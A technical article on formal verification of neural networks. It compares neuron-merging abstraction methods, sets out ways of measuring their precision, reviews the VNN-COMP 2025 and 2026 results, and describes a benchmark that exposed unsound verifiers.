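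A region-wide error bound ε gives a two-sided enclosure, because the original network's output must lie within ε of the abstract network's output. Xiang and Shao's joint network can provide such a bound for a clustered network. Their construction requires the original network to have at least as many hidden layers as the clustered one, which clustering ensures.

In the example, the joint network computes 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.8x). It has three hidden neurons, one more than the original. The true difference is 0.2x, but the bound depends on how the verifier computes it. Interval propagation gives a difference between −1.8 and 2, which is too loose to be useful here. Zonotopes give the exact range, 0 to 0.2.

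With ε = 0.2, the original output is at most 2.2 on [0, 1]. Keeping the sign of the difference gives a tighter bound, because it shows that the clustered network's output is never below the original's. This makes 2x a proven upper bound, as in category merging. The conversion therefore recovers the stronger guarantee, but it requires analysing a network larger than the original network we wanted to avoid verifying.

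### Why sampled bounds belong in a separate class

δ-bisimulation proves neither of the example's two properties, but every conclusion drawn from its repaired bound is true. A sampled error bound can be much smaller and still lead to a false conclusion. The problem is not a lack of precision, because no finite sample limits what a network does between the sampled points.

The error can be as large as we like. We can show this by adding two neurons to the original example, ReLU(x − 0.5) with outgoing weight 10 and ReLU(−x) with outgoing weight 1. Both output 0 at the sample x = 0.5, so clustering can merge them and keep the second. The sampled error bound is still 0.1. But at x = 1, the original network returns 6.8 and the abstract network returns 2. Raising the weight from 10 to 1,000 would increase the error to almost 500 without changing the bound.

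More samples would catch this case, and clustering on representative data may well give a network that behaves almost identically in practice. Chau and colleagues found that merging based on data preserved accuracy better than merging based on weights. But even if the merged network is accurate, a proof about it doesn't automatically apply to the original. Clustering and LiNNA should not be ranked with the sound methods unless someone has also computed a region-wide bound for their networks, and the time that takes should count towards the method's runtime.

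## How should precision be measured?

Sound abstractions differ in how much behaviour they add to that of the original network. Papers measure this in at least seven ways: output ranges, gaps between the original and abstract networks, properties proved, regions certified, rounds of refinement, final network sizes and test accuracy. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Most of the measures also depend on the back-end verifier, so it helps to separate the verifier's contribution first.

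### Splitting the looseness

Suppose the property is y ≤ c. Let M be the original network's true maximum on the input region, M̂ the abstract network's true maximum, and B the upper bound that the back-end computes on the abstract network. The total looseness is then

B − M = (B − M̂) + (M̂ − M).

The back-end contributes B − M̂ to the total looseness, B − M, and the abstraction contributes M̂ − M. If the back-end and the abstraction are both sound, neither contribution can be negative. The proof succeeds when B ≤ c, that is, when the total looseness is at most the property's slack, c − M.

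The table applies this to the small network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1. For bucket merging, the bucket is wide enough to delete both neurons. Each looseness entry gives the value at the top of the range, then at the bottom.

| Network | Back-end | True range | Computed range | Back-end's looseness | Abstraction's looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Intervals | [0, 2] | [0, 3] | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
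| Original | Zonotopes | [0, 2] | [−0.5, 2] | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Bucket merging | Zonotopes | [0, 3] | [0, 3] | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Interval-weight merging | Intervals | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

Shrinking the network removes the back-end's looseness in both cases. With zonotopes, bucket merging loosens the upper bound but raises the lower bound from −0.5 to 0. Zonotopes can therefore prove y ≥ −0.1 on the smaller network but not on the original.

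Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a back-end of this kind loses a little precision at every unstable ReLU, meaning one that can be either on or off within the region. The back-end also ignores some of the relations between neurons in the same layer, and loose bounds in early layers make later bounds looser. A smaller network usually has fewer unstable ReLUs, and bucket merging turns deleted neurons into constant intervals, which zonotopes can add exactly.

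A good result may be due to the abstraction, the back-end verifier, or a lucky combination of the two. Chau and colleagues gave this as a reason for not comparing LiNNA with category merging. They would have had to attach a verifier to LiNNA, and would then mostly have been comparing verifiers.

### Output ranges and gaps

Dividing the width of the computed output range by the width of the exact range shows how much the computed range overestimates the exact one. In a small example from *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), interval propagation gives [−56, 32], which is 1.7 times as wide as the exact range, [−33, 18.89]. The computed range is tight enough to prove that the output y satisfies y ≤ 40, but too loose to prove y ≤ 20, even though that is also true.

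Width also includes parts of the output that don't affect whether the property holds. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports average widths for every ACAS Xu output on the input region of a property that constrains only the first output, which must be at most 1,500.

For robustness, precision should be measured on the range of the difference between class scores, because the scores' separate ranges can mislead even when they are exact. Suppose the right class always scores 1 more than the wrong one, whose score varies from 0 to 10. The exact ranges, [1, 11] and [0, 10], overlap, so they don't prove that the right class always scores higher, even though the difference is always 1.

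Another measure is the largest gap between the outputs of the original and abstract networks at the same input. If the abstract output is an interval, the gap is measured to the endpoint farther from the original output. A proven bound on the gap over an input region can be used for any property on that region. But the largest gap may occur where the output is far from the property's threshold. In the two-neuron example on [0, 1], the largest gap is 1.8 for bucket merging and 0.2 for category merging, yet only bucket merging gives the exact maximum output. Proving a bound on the gap also requires analysing both networks together, as Xiang and Shao do.

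### Proofs, regions and refinement steps

The share of properties proved at a fixed network size is the measure closest to what a user wants to know. A method proves a property when the property's slack is at least the total looseness, so the share depends heavily on which properties the experimenters chose. If most of them have plenty of slack, every method scores near 100%. Experimenters should leave out false properties, since no sound method can prove them.

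Measured precision also depends on which network is tested. Salman and colleagues tested MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Their tightest relaxation proved robustness for 38% of the test images on a network trained against adversarial attacks and 83% on a network trained to be easy to verify.

Precision can also be measured by searching for the largest region on which the proof succeeds, rather than fixing the region in advance. This gives a number for each input instead of a yes or no, so it still distinguishes methods when they all prove the standard properties. An attack gives an upper limit on the region's size, because the property fails once the region contains a counterexample. On normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, Salman and colleagues certified radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's limit. Some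 of that gap may come from the attack, which can miss closer counterexamples. They used only ten images per dataset because the tightest relaxation takes so much computation.

Bucket merging has to rebuild the abstract network whenever the region grows, so the largest certified radius measures the whole procedure. With category merging, the radius can measure a single abstract network.

The number of spurious counterexamples or refinement steps shows how far the first abstract network was from being precise enough. The number also depends on how many neurons each step restores and which counterexample the verifier returns. Ladner and Althoff's search for a suitable network size uses no counterexamples, so it would score zero however imprecise its networks were.

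Restoring neurons in fewer steps isn't always better. Chau and colleagues compared three rules for restoring neurons after the abstract network mislabels an image. A rule that tries every deleted neuron needed the fewest restorations, with a median of one or two per image. But it averaged 4 seconds per image, compared with less than a second for a rule that restores the neuron with the largest error, and it produced less accurate networks.

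### Final size and "reduction rate"

Some papers report the size of the final network, on which the verifier settled the query. This single number combines size and precision, but the reported average usually leaves out queries that timed out. The final network may also be larger than necessary, because a refinement step can add more than the query requires.

Neuron counts are also a poor guide to difficulty, as category merging showed on ACAS Xu. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses two other indicators. One is the share of stable neurons, which are always on or always off in the region. The other is the number of linear regions, the pieces of the input space on which the network is a single linear function.

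"Reduction rate" has opposite meanings in different papers. In the LiNNA paper, Chau and colleagues define it as the share of neurons removed, 1 − m/n, where n is the original number of neurons and m is the number left. Ashok and colleagues also report the share removed, but Ladner and Althoff use the term for the share that remains. A network that keeps 10% of its neurons therefore has a reduction rate of 90% in the LiNNA paper and 10% in Ladner and Althoff's.

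Which neurons are counted also matters. Halving the number of hidden neurons in an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 200 neurons leaves 70% of the neurons if the count includes the 784 inputs and 10 outputs, which stay the same.

### Why test accuracy is a different thing

Test accuracy is the share of test inputs that the abstract network labels correctly. Chau and colleagues chose it as their main measure because they want an abstract network to imitate the whole classifier rather than settle whether one property holds. It is a reasonable measure for that aim, but the share of inputs on which the abstract and original networks agree would be more direct, since two networks that are both 97% accurate can disagree on up to 6% of inputs.

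Precision concerns the worst case over a region, so it can't be measured by accuracy, which reflects how similar the abstraction and the original network are on typical data. Ashok and colleagues removed 39.9% of the neurons from a network with six layers of 300 neurons, and its accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. In their lifting experiment on a network of the same shape, removing 19.4% was enough to prevent any proof from carrying over to the original.

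A precise abstraction can also have poor accuracy. A bucket-merged network built for the region around one image may be precise enough to prove robustness there and still mislabel most other images. Accuracy is undefined for a category-merged network, because its single output encodes the property, not a label.

### A curve instead of a point

Ladner and Althoff varied the bucket tolerance δ on two MNIST networks with six layers of 200 neurons, one with sigmoid activations and one with ReLUs. The table shows their results when each pixel can change by 0.005. "Verified" is the number of images verified on the reduced network as a share of those verified on the original.

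| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid, remaining | Sigmoid, verified | ReLU, remaining | ReLU, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.9% | 69% | 55.0% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37.0% | 99% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42.4% | 100% | 55.7% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 51.5% | 100% | 56.1% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 63.8% | 100% | 56.2% | 100% |

A single row of the sigmoid network's results would misrepresent the method. At δ = 0.1 it looks aggressive and imprecise, and at δ = 0.0001 precise but not very useful. Together, the rows show that the method recovers most of its precision as the share of neurons kept rises from 24% to 37%, and that keeping more than 42% gains nothing on these images.

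The ReLU network hardly changes in size, because most of the deleted neurons are always off. Yet the largest tolerance still loses a quarter of the proofs. With a pixel change of 0.001, the largest tolerance, δ = 0.1, leaves more neurons than δ = 0.01 (31.4% versus 28.5%) and verifies fewer images (92% versus 100%). Ladner and Althoff explain that merging too much in early layers can widen the bounds in later ones, so fewer neurons there fit into a bucket.

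To compare two methods, one would plot each method's share of proofs against the size of the abstract network, using the same original network and back-end. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how large an abstract network the user can handle, which comparing a single point from each curve would not show.

A curve of proof rates still can't show differences in precision once the rates reach 100%. Across all the pixel changes and tolerances that Ladner and Althoff tried, 22 of the 30 rates are 100%. A rate of 100% means only that the reduced network did as well as the original with the same zonotopes, and it doesn't show how much slack was left. Plotting the output bounds against network size avoids this problem. Ladner and Althoff did this for one difficult digit, and the bounds tightened quickly as the network grew.

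### Finding the exact range

Splitting the looseness requires the true maxima M and M̂, and mixed-integer programming can find them for small networks. Take a ReLU with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The program gives it a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, these constraints force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. A stable neuron needs no such variable. The solver then maximizes the output over all inputs and all choices of a.

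The running time depends on how tight the bounds l and u are. Plate and colleagues found that interval propagation makes these bounds grow exponentially with network depth. Tightening them with linear programs roughly halved the ranges and cut the solving time by 43% on average. Their networks had two inputs and up to ten hidden layers of 50 neurons. The solver was limited to 300 seconds per network, and the tighter bounds hardly increased the number it solved within that time.

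A second method gives an independent check. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its maximum over a box lies at a corner of one of its linear regions. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) uses this for networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. Each ReLU switches along a plane and the box has six faces, which makes 38 planes. Every candidate corner is the intersection of three of these planes, so there are only 8,436 candidates to try. On 44 networks, the results matched mixed-integer programming to within 10⁻¹⁴. But with ten inputs, the same 32 ReLUs would give about 16 billion candidates.

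Exact ranges are most practical for small networks with very few inputs. ACAS Xu, with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, is probably near the limit. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* notes that branch and bound can reach exact sets given enough time, but gives no running times for this. For image classifiers, training matters as much as size. Salman and colleagues gave an exact solver an hour per query on MNIST networks with 200 hidden neurons. It settled every query on the networks trained for easy verification, but not every query on the others.

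Exact methods can also keep some ReLUs exact and relax the rest. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does this because the description of the exact set grows with the number of unstable ReLUs, while relaxing all of them loses too much precision.

When the exact range is too hard to compute, some researchers estimate it by sampling. *RampoNN* (2025) treats the outputs of about ten million random inputs as the "ground truth". Sampling can badly underestimate the range when the network has many inputs. Suppose a network adds up 100 inputs that each lie between 0 and 1. Its output can be anything from 0 to 100, but ten million random samples would span only about 35 to 65. An exact enclosure would then look more than three times too wide.

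Searching for high outputs works better than sampling at random. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, follow the network's gradient uphill and restart near the best input so far whenever progress stalls. The output they reach is attainable, so the true maximum, M, lies between it and the best proven upper bound. This limits the possible looseness even when M is unknown.

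### When precision can be ordered by proof

Verifiers that propagate sets through an unchanged network can sometimes be ranked by precision without experiments. The network and region are fixed, so if one method's set for each ReLU always lies inside another's, its final bounds can't be worse.

Salman and colleagues use this to compare verifiers that replace each ReLU by a convex set. The tightest convex set for a single ReLU considered alone is the triangle given by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). For z between −1 and 1, the triangle lies inside both the interval [0, 1] and the zonotope's strip. Neither the interval nor the strip contains the other, which is why each gave a better bound at one end of the small network's range. The triangle gives that network's exact range, 0 to 2.

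No method that relaxes each ReLU separately in this way can be more precise than the triangle, a limit that Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. To measure its effect, they used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds it allows. On the adversarially trained network that gave 38%, a much faster relaxation had already proved robustness for 29% of the images, and an exact solver proved it for at least 66%. So no method in this class could prove robustness for most of the images that the faster relaxation missed and the exact solver proved robust.

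Later work found ways past the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but considers the ReLU together with the neuron's weighted sum and the bounds on its inputs. An example in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows why this helps. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the larger of two inputs. If both lie between 0 and 1, its maximum is 1, but the triangle allows 1.5 because it uses only the fact that x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂, and adding this constraint gives the exact bound.

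The size of an improvement can sometimes be proved too. Standard methods handle a ball-shaped input region by first enclosing it in a box. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows that, for a layer of n ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, avoiding this step can tighten the relaxation by a factor of up to √n, or 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

Mao and colleagues also proved that the error in a fixed convex relaxation's bounds can be arbitrarily large, depending on the ReLU network. This holds for any input region and however many neurons the relaxation treats together. Splitting the region into pieces can restore exact bounds, as can adding neurons that leave the network's function unchanged. However, their construction for adding neurons needs the exact bounds in advance, so it is not a practical method.

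The back-end's looseness thus depends on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes. Merging more neurons in an abstract network can't lower its true maximum, because a sound merge only adds behaviour. But it can lower the bound that a convex back-end computes, so even if one abstract network is proven to be more precise than another, the back-end may prove fewer properties with it.

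## What have existing comparisons and competitions shown?

Few experiments compare abstraction methods from different families. None appears to run category merging, interval-weight merging and bucket merging on the same networks with the same back-end. The closest test, by Chau and colleagues, measures accuracy, not proofs. Ladner and Althoff compare their method with results from other papers. Annual competitions test many verifiers under common rules, but they score whole tools. No entrant in 2025 or 2026 describes merging neurons.

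### LiNNA against DeepAbstract and bisimulation

Chau and colleagues compared LiNNA with DeepAbstract's clustering and with Prabhakar's δ-bisimulation. They removed a growing share of the neurons from each classifier and measured the accuracy of the smaller network on test images. On an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, LiNNA was the most accurate at every size, followed by DeepAbstract and then bisimulation.

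On a network of the same shape for FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, accuracy under LiNNA held steady until about 40% of the neurons remained, while under bisimulation it was already falling rapidly with 60% remaining. On MNIST networks with four hidden layers, apparently of 400 or more neurons each, LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. Bisimulation could remove 55%, which left more than twice as many neurons.

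The table shows the median time in seconds to reduce an MNIST network. Chau and colleagues ran only the two faster methods on the wider networks.

| Hidden layers × neurons | LiNNA, greedy search | LiNNA, variance rule | DeepAbstract | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 55.70 | 1.48 | 187.03 | 1.07 |
| 6 × 100 | 166.15 | 2.55 | 756.35 | 1.61 |
| 4 × 200 | – | 1.95 | – | 2.53 |
| 4 × 400 | – | 2.55 | – | 5.84 |

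Bisimulation is the fastest method on narrow networks but is slower than LiNNA's variance rule once the layers have 200 neurons, presumably because it compares every pair of neurons in a layer, weight by weight.

DeepAbstract's time is harder to interpret because Ashok and colleagues reported only 18 seconds for clustering and lifting on a larger network, with six layers of 300 neurons. The difference may come from the search for the number of clusters, which has to test the network's accuracy repeatedly. If so, the two papers timed different parts of the method.

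The bisimulation results also need caution. Chau and colleagues' implementation groups neurons with a general-purpose clustering algorithm that they hoped would capture the intended behaviour. The implementation then keeps a random neuron from each group, which can be a poor choice. Suppose three neurons in a group have incoming weights of 0.8, 1 and 1.2. Keeping the middle one changes no weight by more than 0.2, but a random choice keeps one of the others two times out of three and changes a weight by 0.4. A better implementation might remove more than 55% of the neurons. Results are also missing for some CIFAR-10 networks because Chau and colleagues had trouble finding suitable values of δ.

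### Data or weights?

Chau and colleagues also ran a version of LiNNA that uses only weights, to separate the effect of using data from the effect of combining several neurons. With DeepAbstract, which uses data and single representatives, their comparison covered all four combinations of data or weights with single representatives or several neurons.

On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, the two data-based methods were generally more accurate than the two weight-based ones. Combinations were less consistently useful. Among the weight-based methods, bisimulation did better when few neurons were removed and LiNNA did better when many were.

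However, the test favours data-based merging, because the test images resemble the images used to choose the merges. For example, the pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black. Two neurons that differ only in their weights from those pixels give the same outputs on ordinary digits, so a data-based method can merge them without reducing accuracy. But in a robustness query, the edge pixels can change too. If 100 of them can each rise by 0.1, and the two weights for each pixel differ by 0.2, the neurons' weighted sums can differ by 2.

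Data-based merging is therefore a good way to imitate a classifier on typical images, but the experiment doesn't show that it would lead to more proofs.

### Could category merging have been included?

Chau and colleagues left out category merging partly because they expected a comparison to mostly reflect differences between the verifiers. That would happen if each abstraction method were tested with its own verifier, but category merging and LiNNA both produce ordinary ReLU networks, so the same verifier can check both.

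Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments show that abstraction methods can be compared by keeping the back-end verifier the same. The totals differed between Marabou and Planet, but with either one we can see how much Merge and Freeze added.

Category merging also builds the property into the network. That is a good reason not to compare accuracy, but it doesn't rule out comparing proofs.

A bigger obstacle is that LiNNA would first need an error bound for the whole region, which takes time to compute.

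This obstacle doesn't apply to the sound methods. The interval methods need a back-end that accepts intervals, but Ladner and Althoff point out that a verifier can treat an interval bias as an extra input, so most existing verifiers could check a bucket-merged network.

Zhong and colleagues had another reason for not comparing their exact merging with other reduction tools. Those tools had results only for ACAS Xu, whose networks the team considered too small for a meaningful comparison. Merge and Freeze also runs on image classifiers, so this gap comes from the experiments rather than from a limit of the methods.

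### Comparisons with published figures

Ladner and Althoff compared bucket merging with DeepAbstract on ReLU networks with six layers of 100, 200 and 500 neurons, taking DeepAbstract's figures from its paper. With a bucket tolerance of 0.005, their networks were about as small as those DeepAbstract produces when it only has to preserve accuracy. They add that DeepAbstract keeps 80–90% of the neurons when it has to give formal guarantees. Even that overstates how well DeepAbstract does, because its lifted proofs aren't sound.

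The comparison favours bucket merging in another respect, because DeepAbstract builds one network for the whole dataset, while bucket merging builds a new one for the region around each digit image. A neuron that is off for every input near one image may be on near another, so only bucket merging can delete it for the first image.

Such neurons account for most of the reduction on ReLU networks, so the comparison mainly shows how small a network can be if it only has to cover one small region. This is useful for checking images one at a time, because the reduced network is quick to build, but not for getting a single small network that covers all images.

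The comparison with INNAbstract, an interval-weight method, uses the ACAS Xu networks. According to Ladner and Althoff, INNAbstract can reduce these networks to 10 neurons in total, but the output ranges then have a radius of up to 10¹⁷. One standard ACAS Xu property requires an output to stay below 1,500, and ranges this wide can't prove it.

Extreme ranges are expected at that size because the loss of precision compounds with depth. If a method merges each layer of 50 neurons into one and the largest weight is 14, the output bound can grow by a factor of 700 per layer, or about 10¹⁷ over six layers.

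Ladner and Althoff's own ACAS Xu network kept about 184 of its 300 hidden neurons, so they are comparing a very small abstraction that holds for all inputs with a much larger one that holds for a single region. The figure of 10¹⁷ is a strong argument against shrinking ACAS Xu to 10 neurons. But interval-weight bounds tighten as the abstract network grows, so we can't infer from it how the method would perform with 184 neurons.

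Ladner and Althoff's experiments show that bucket merging saves time while keeping most or all of the proofs, but they provide little evidence on whether it makes new proofs possible. The verification rates cover only images that zonotopes could already verify on the original network. On the sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons, zonotopes needed only 0.97 seconds per image without any reduction.

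### How the verification competition works

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Kaulen and colleagues describe the rules for 2025, which changed little in 2026. Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related queries. They supply the networks in a standard file format called ONNX and the properties in another called VNN-LIB. Each query has its own time limit, and the limits within a benchmark should total at most six hours.

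The organizers run every tool on Amazon's cloud service. Each team chooses one of three similarly priced types of machine. Two have a graphics processor (GPU), and the third instead has a larger number of ordinary processors (CPUs). Teams also tune their own tools, but must choose the settings before the organizers publish the final queries.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A timeout or an "unknown" answer scores zero. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample that works on the network.

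The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. This gives every benchmark the same weight, however many queries it has. In 2026, for example, a benchmark on safety certificates for control systems had 12 queries and one on classifying sentences had 1,080. If the best tool solves every query, each one is worth 8.3 points in the first benchmark and 0.09 in the second.

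Since 2025 there has been no bonus for speed. Cutting the time for a proof from 60 seconds to one earns nothing extra if both times are within the limit. This matters for abstraction because much of the published evidence for it consists of shorter running times.

### The results for 2025 and 2026

Eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, which the participants chose by vote, and an extended track had 9. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4.

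NNV placed fifth and nnenum sixth when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly. Their order reversed when the organizers allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding errors.

The 2026 competition was larger. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools from 11 teams. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the extended track had 6 benchmarks with 245 queries. The table shows the top nine tools in the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400. The last column includes violations reported without a valid counterexample.

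| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
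| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Vibecheck, a new tool, came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Like α,β-CROWN, it combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. Ladner and colleagues note that tools of this kind again performed best.

### No entrant describes merging neurons

None of the tool descriptions from 2025 or 2026 mentions replacing the network with a smaller one. Some mention abstraction, but in the sense of simplifying sets of values. For example, nnenum uses "multiple levels of abstraction" to propagate sets through the unchanged network.

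CORA is the most surprising case, because Ladner and Althoff belong to its team and planned to include bucket merging in its public release. The competition entries describe zonotopes, splitting and a procedure that narrows down the unsafe inputs, but they don't mention merging. The code may still include it, but the team evidently didn't highlight it.

One possible reason is that the published methods don't fit the competition well. Many of the competition's networks have convolutions, skip connections or attention, whereas most merging methods were designed for fully connected ReLU networks. The time limits are also short, at 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query in 2025. Category merging usually needed far longer on the harder queries in its first experiments, though these used older computers and an older verifier, so the method might be faster today.

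Another possible reason is that smaller networks aren't always easier to verify. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be robust. The benchmark's author first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 queries for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. On CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255, 6.58% of the queries timed out on the standard network and 14.33% on a wider one. With changes of up to 8/255, about 1.3% timed out on each. The two networks were trained separately and compute different functions, so this is only indirect evidence about abstraction.

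ReluSplitter is probably the benchmark best suited to network reduction. It takes an existing query and rewrites the network to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons, which makes the property harder to verify. A reduction method that could undo this rewriting would recover the easier query with no loss of precision. The 2026 regular track included 120 queries from this benchmark.

### Why whole-tool scores hide the abstraction's share

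Even if a tool with neuron merging entered and won, its score wouldn't show how much the merging had helped, because the score also depends on how the tool searches for counterexamples, computes bounds, splits cases and uses the hardware.

Tools that use the same main kinds of sets can still get very different results. NNV proved 1,028 properties in 2026, while n2v, its Python successor from the same university group, proved 632. Implementation may explain part of the gap, but the tools' settings also differed, so we can't attribute it to any one cause.

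Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN comes closer to isolating the effect of a single technique, branch and bound. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples with a standard attack and then tries bound propagation, using the same software library as α,β-CROWN but without branch and bound. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Branch and bound probably accounts for much of the difference, but α,β-CROWN also has other improvements and ran on a machine with a GPU, while SuperSimple ran on one without.

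Counterexamples also account for 37% of the queries that α,β-CROWN solved and 65% of those that SuperSimple solved. An attack can find a counterexample directly on the original network, and a precise abstraction helps mainly with properties that are true, so the points scored for counterexamples are weak evidence of precision.

A tool's score also depends on how many kinds of network it supports. In 2026, Bright solved more queries (2,048) than NNV (1,991) or CORA (1,776) but finished behind both. It supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and it scores zero on any benchmark it doesn't enter. A tool built around category merging would also lose points on networks it couldn't handle, however well it did on the rest.

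Small bugs can determine a tool's ranking. A new tool called Agate gave 955 wrong answers and finished last with a score of zero. Its developer traced many of them to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

### Verifiers that complement each other

Lower-ranked tools are also often still needed, which a ranking doesn't show. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other didn't.

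Two measures show how much a tool adds to a group of tools better than the total number of queries it solves. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of queries that only it solves. Its Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its total credit when the credit for each query is split equally among the tools that solve it.

Suppose tool A solves 80 of 100 queries and tool B solves 75 of those 80. Tool C solves only 30, but neither A nor B can solve 20 of these, and both can solve the other 10. C ranks last by number solved but first by marginal contribution, with 20 against 5 for A and 0 for B. The Shapley values are about 41 for A, 36 for B and 23 for C, which gives C more credit than its total suggests but still ranks it last.

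The same measures can compare a verifier with and without abstraction. In the first robustness experiment with category merging, plain Marabou solved every query that the version with abstraction solved. Abstraction therefore made no marginal contribution, although it made solving those queries much faster. Of the 90 harder ACAS Xu queries, only the version with abstraction solved at least 23. A user with enough computers could run both versions at once and take the first answer.

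### Networks that control physical systems

Tools in VNN-COMP check a network's output for a given set of inputs. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for networks that control a physical system, such as a quadrotor. The network's output changes the state of the system, and the new state becomes the network's next input. Four tools took part in this category in 2026, down from five in 2025, and tackled 12 benchmark problems.

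When an abstract network acts as a controller, any behaviour it adds at one step enlarges the set of possible states at the next, and the extra behaviour can build up over time. A comparison on single queries would miss this effect. Ladner and Althoff's quadrotor example, from an earlier round of ARCH-COMP, is encouraging. With the reduced controller, the set of possible states was only slightly larger than with the original and stayed within the target range. But the quadrotor had nearly settled by then, so there was little movement to amplify any error.

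## How can a claim of soundness be checked?

A method claimed to be sound can still produce false proofs. The theorem behind it may be wrong, the program may not do what the theorem describes, or the computer that runs the network may round numbers that the theorem treats as exact. A check that catches one of these failures can miss the others.

Some published theorems on abstraction are wrong as printed. For example, category merging is sound only if the values entering the merged neurons are non-negative, and several error bounds for clustered networks fail when weights of opposite sign cancel. Working through small networks by hand is enough to expose such errors.

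Program errors can be harder to find, because the right answer to a hard query may be unknown. At the 2023 verification competition, Marabou marked every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, as proved. No tool found a counterexample, so nothing contradicted these results. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

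### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. Verifiers usually start with a quick attack, and an easy counterexample would end the run before the verifier tried to prove anything.

The networks are small and the data is synthetic. For each network, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 random inputs with random labels and put a box around each one. In ten of the boxes, they chose a point near a corner to serve as the counterexample, with every coordinate moved from the original input by at least 98% of the maximum.

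Training then pursues two conflicting aims:

- At the chosen points, the wrong class should score higher than the right one. Training stops pushing once the lead reaches 0.01, because a larger lead makes the point easier for an attack to find.
- Everywhere else in the boxes, the network should answer correctly. An attack repeatedly searches each box for mistakes, and training corrects the ones it finds.

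Correcting a new mistake can bring back an old one, so training also reuses the results of the last 300 attacks on each box. In tests on four settings of one convolutional design, no counterexample stayed hidden when training used only the latest attack. Without the limit on the lead, at most 1.2 out of ten stayed hidden on average.

After training, Zhou and colleagues ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample in a box where an attack succeeded. This left 206 of the original 260, spread over 26 networks. The benchmark also contains 260 queries without a planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

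### The bugs it exposed

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both claimed to prove false properties on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its average. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the step from one patch to the next equals the width of a patch. When it didn't, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Since the two tools made the same mistake for the same reason, agreement between verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

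The 2023 version of Marabou incorrectly reported 19 of the 20 vision transformer instances with planted counterexamples as verified, along with all ten such instances for a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspected a problem in its connection to the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version reported no false proofs, though it doesn't support vision transformers.

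PyRAT made no false claims either, but it proved none of the ordinary queries on the networks with average pooling. A tool that always answered "unknown" would pass the whole test.

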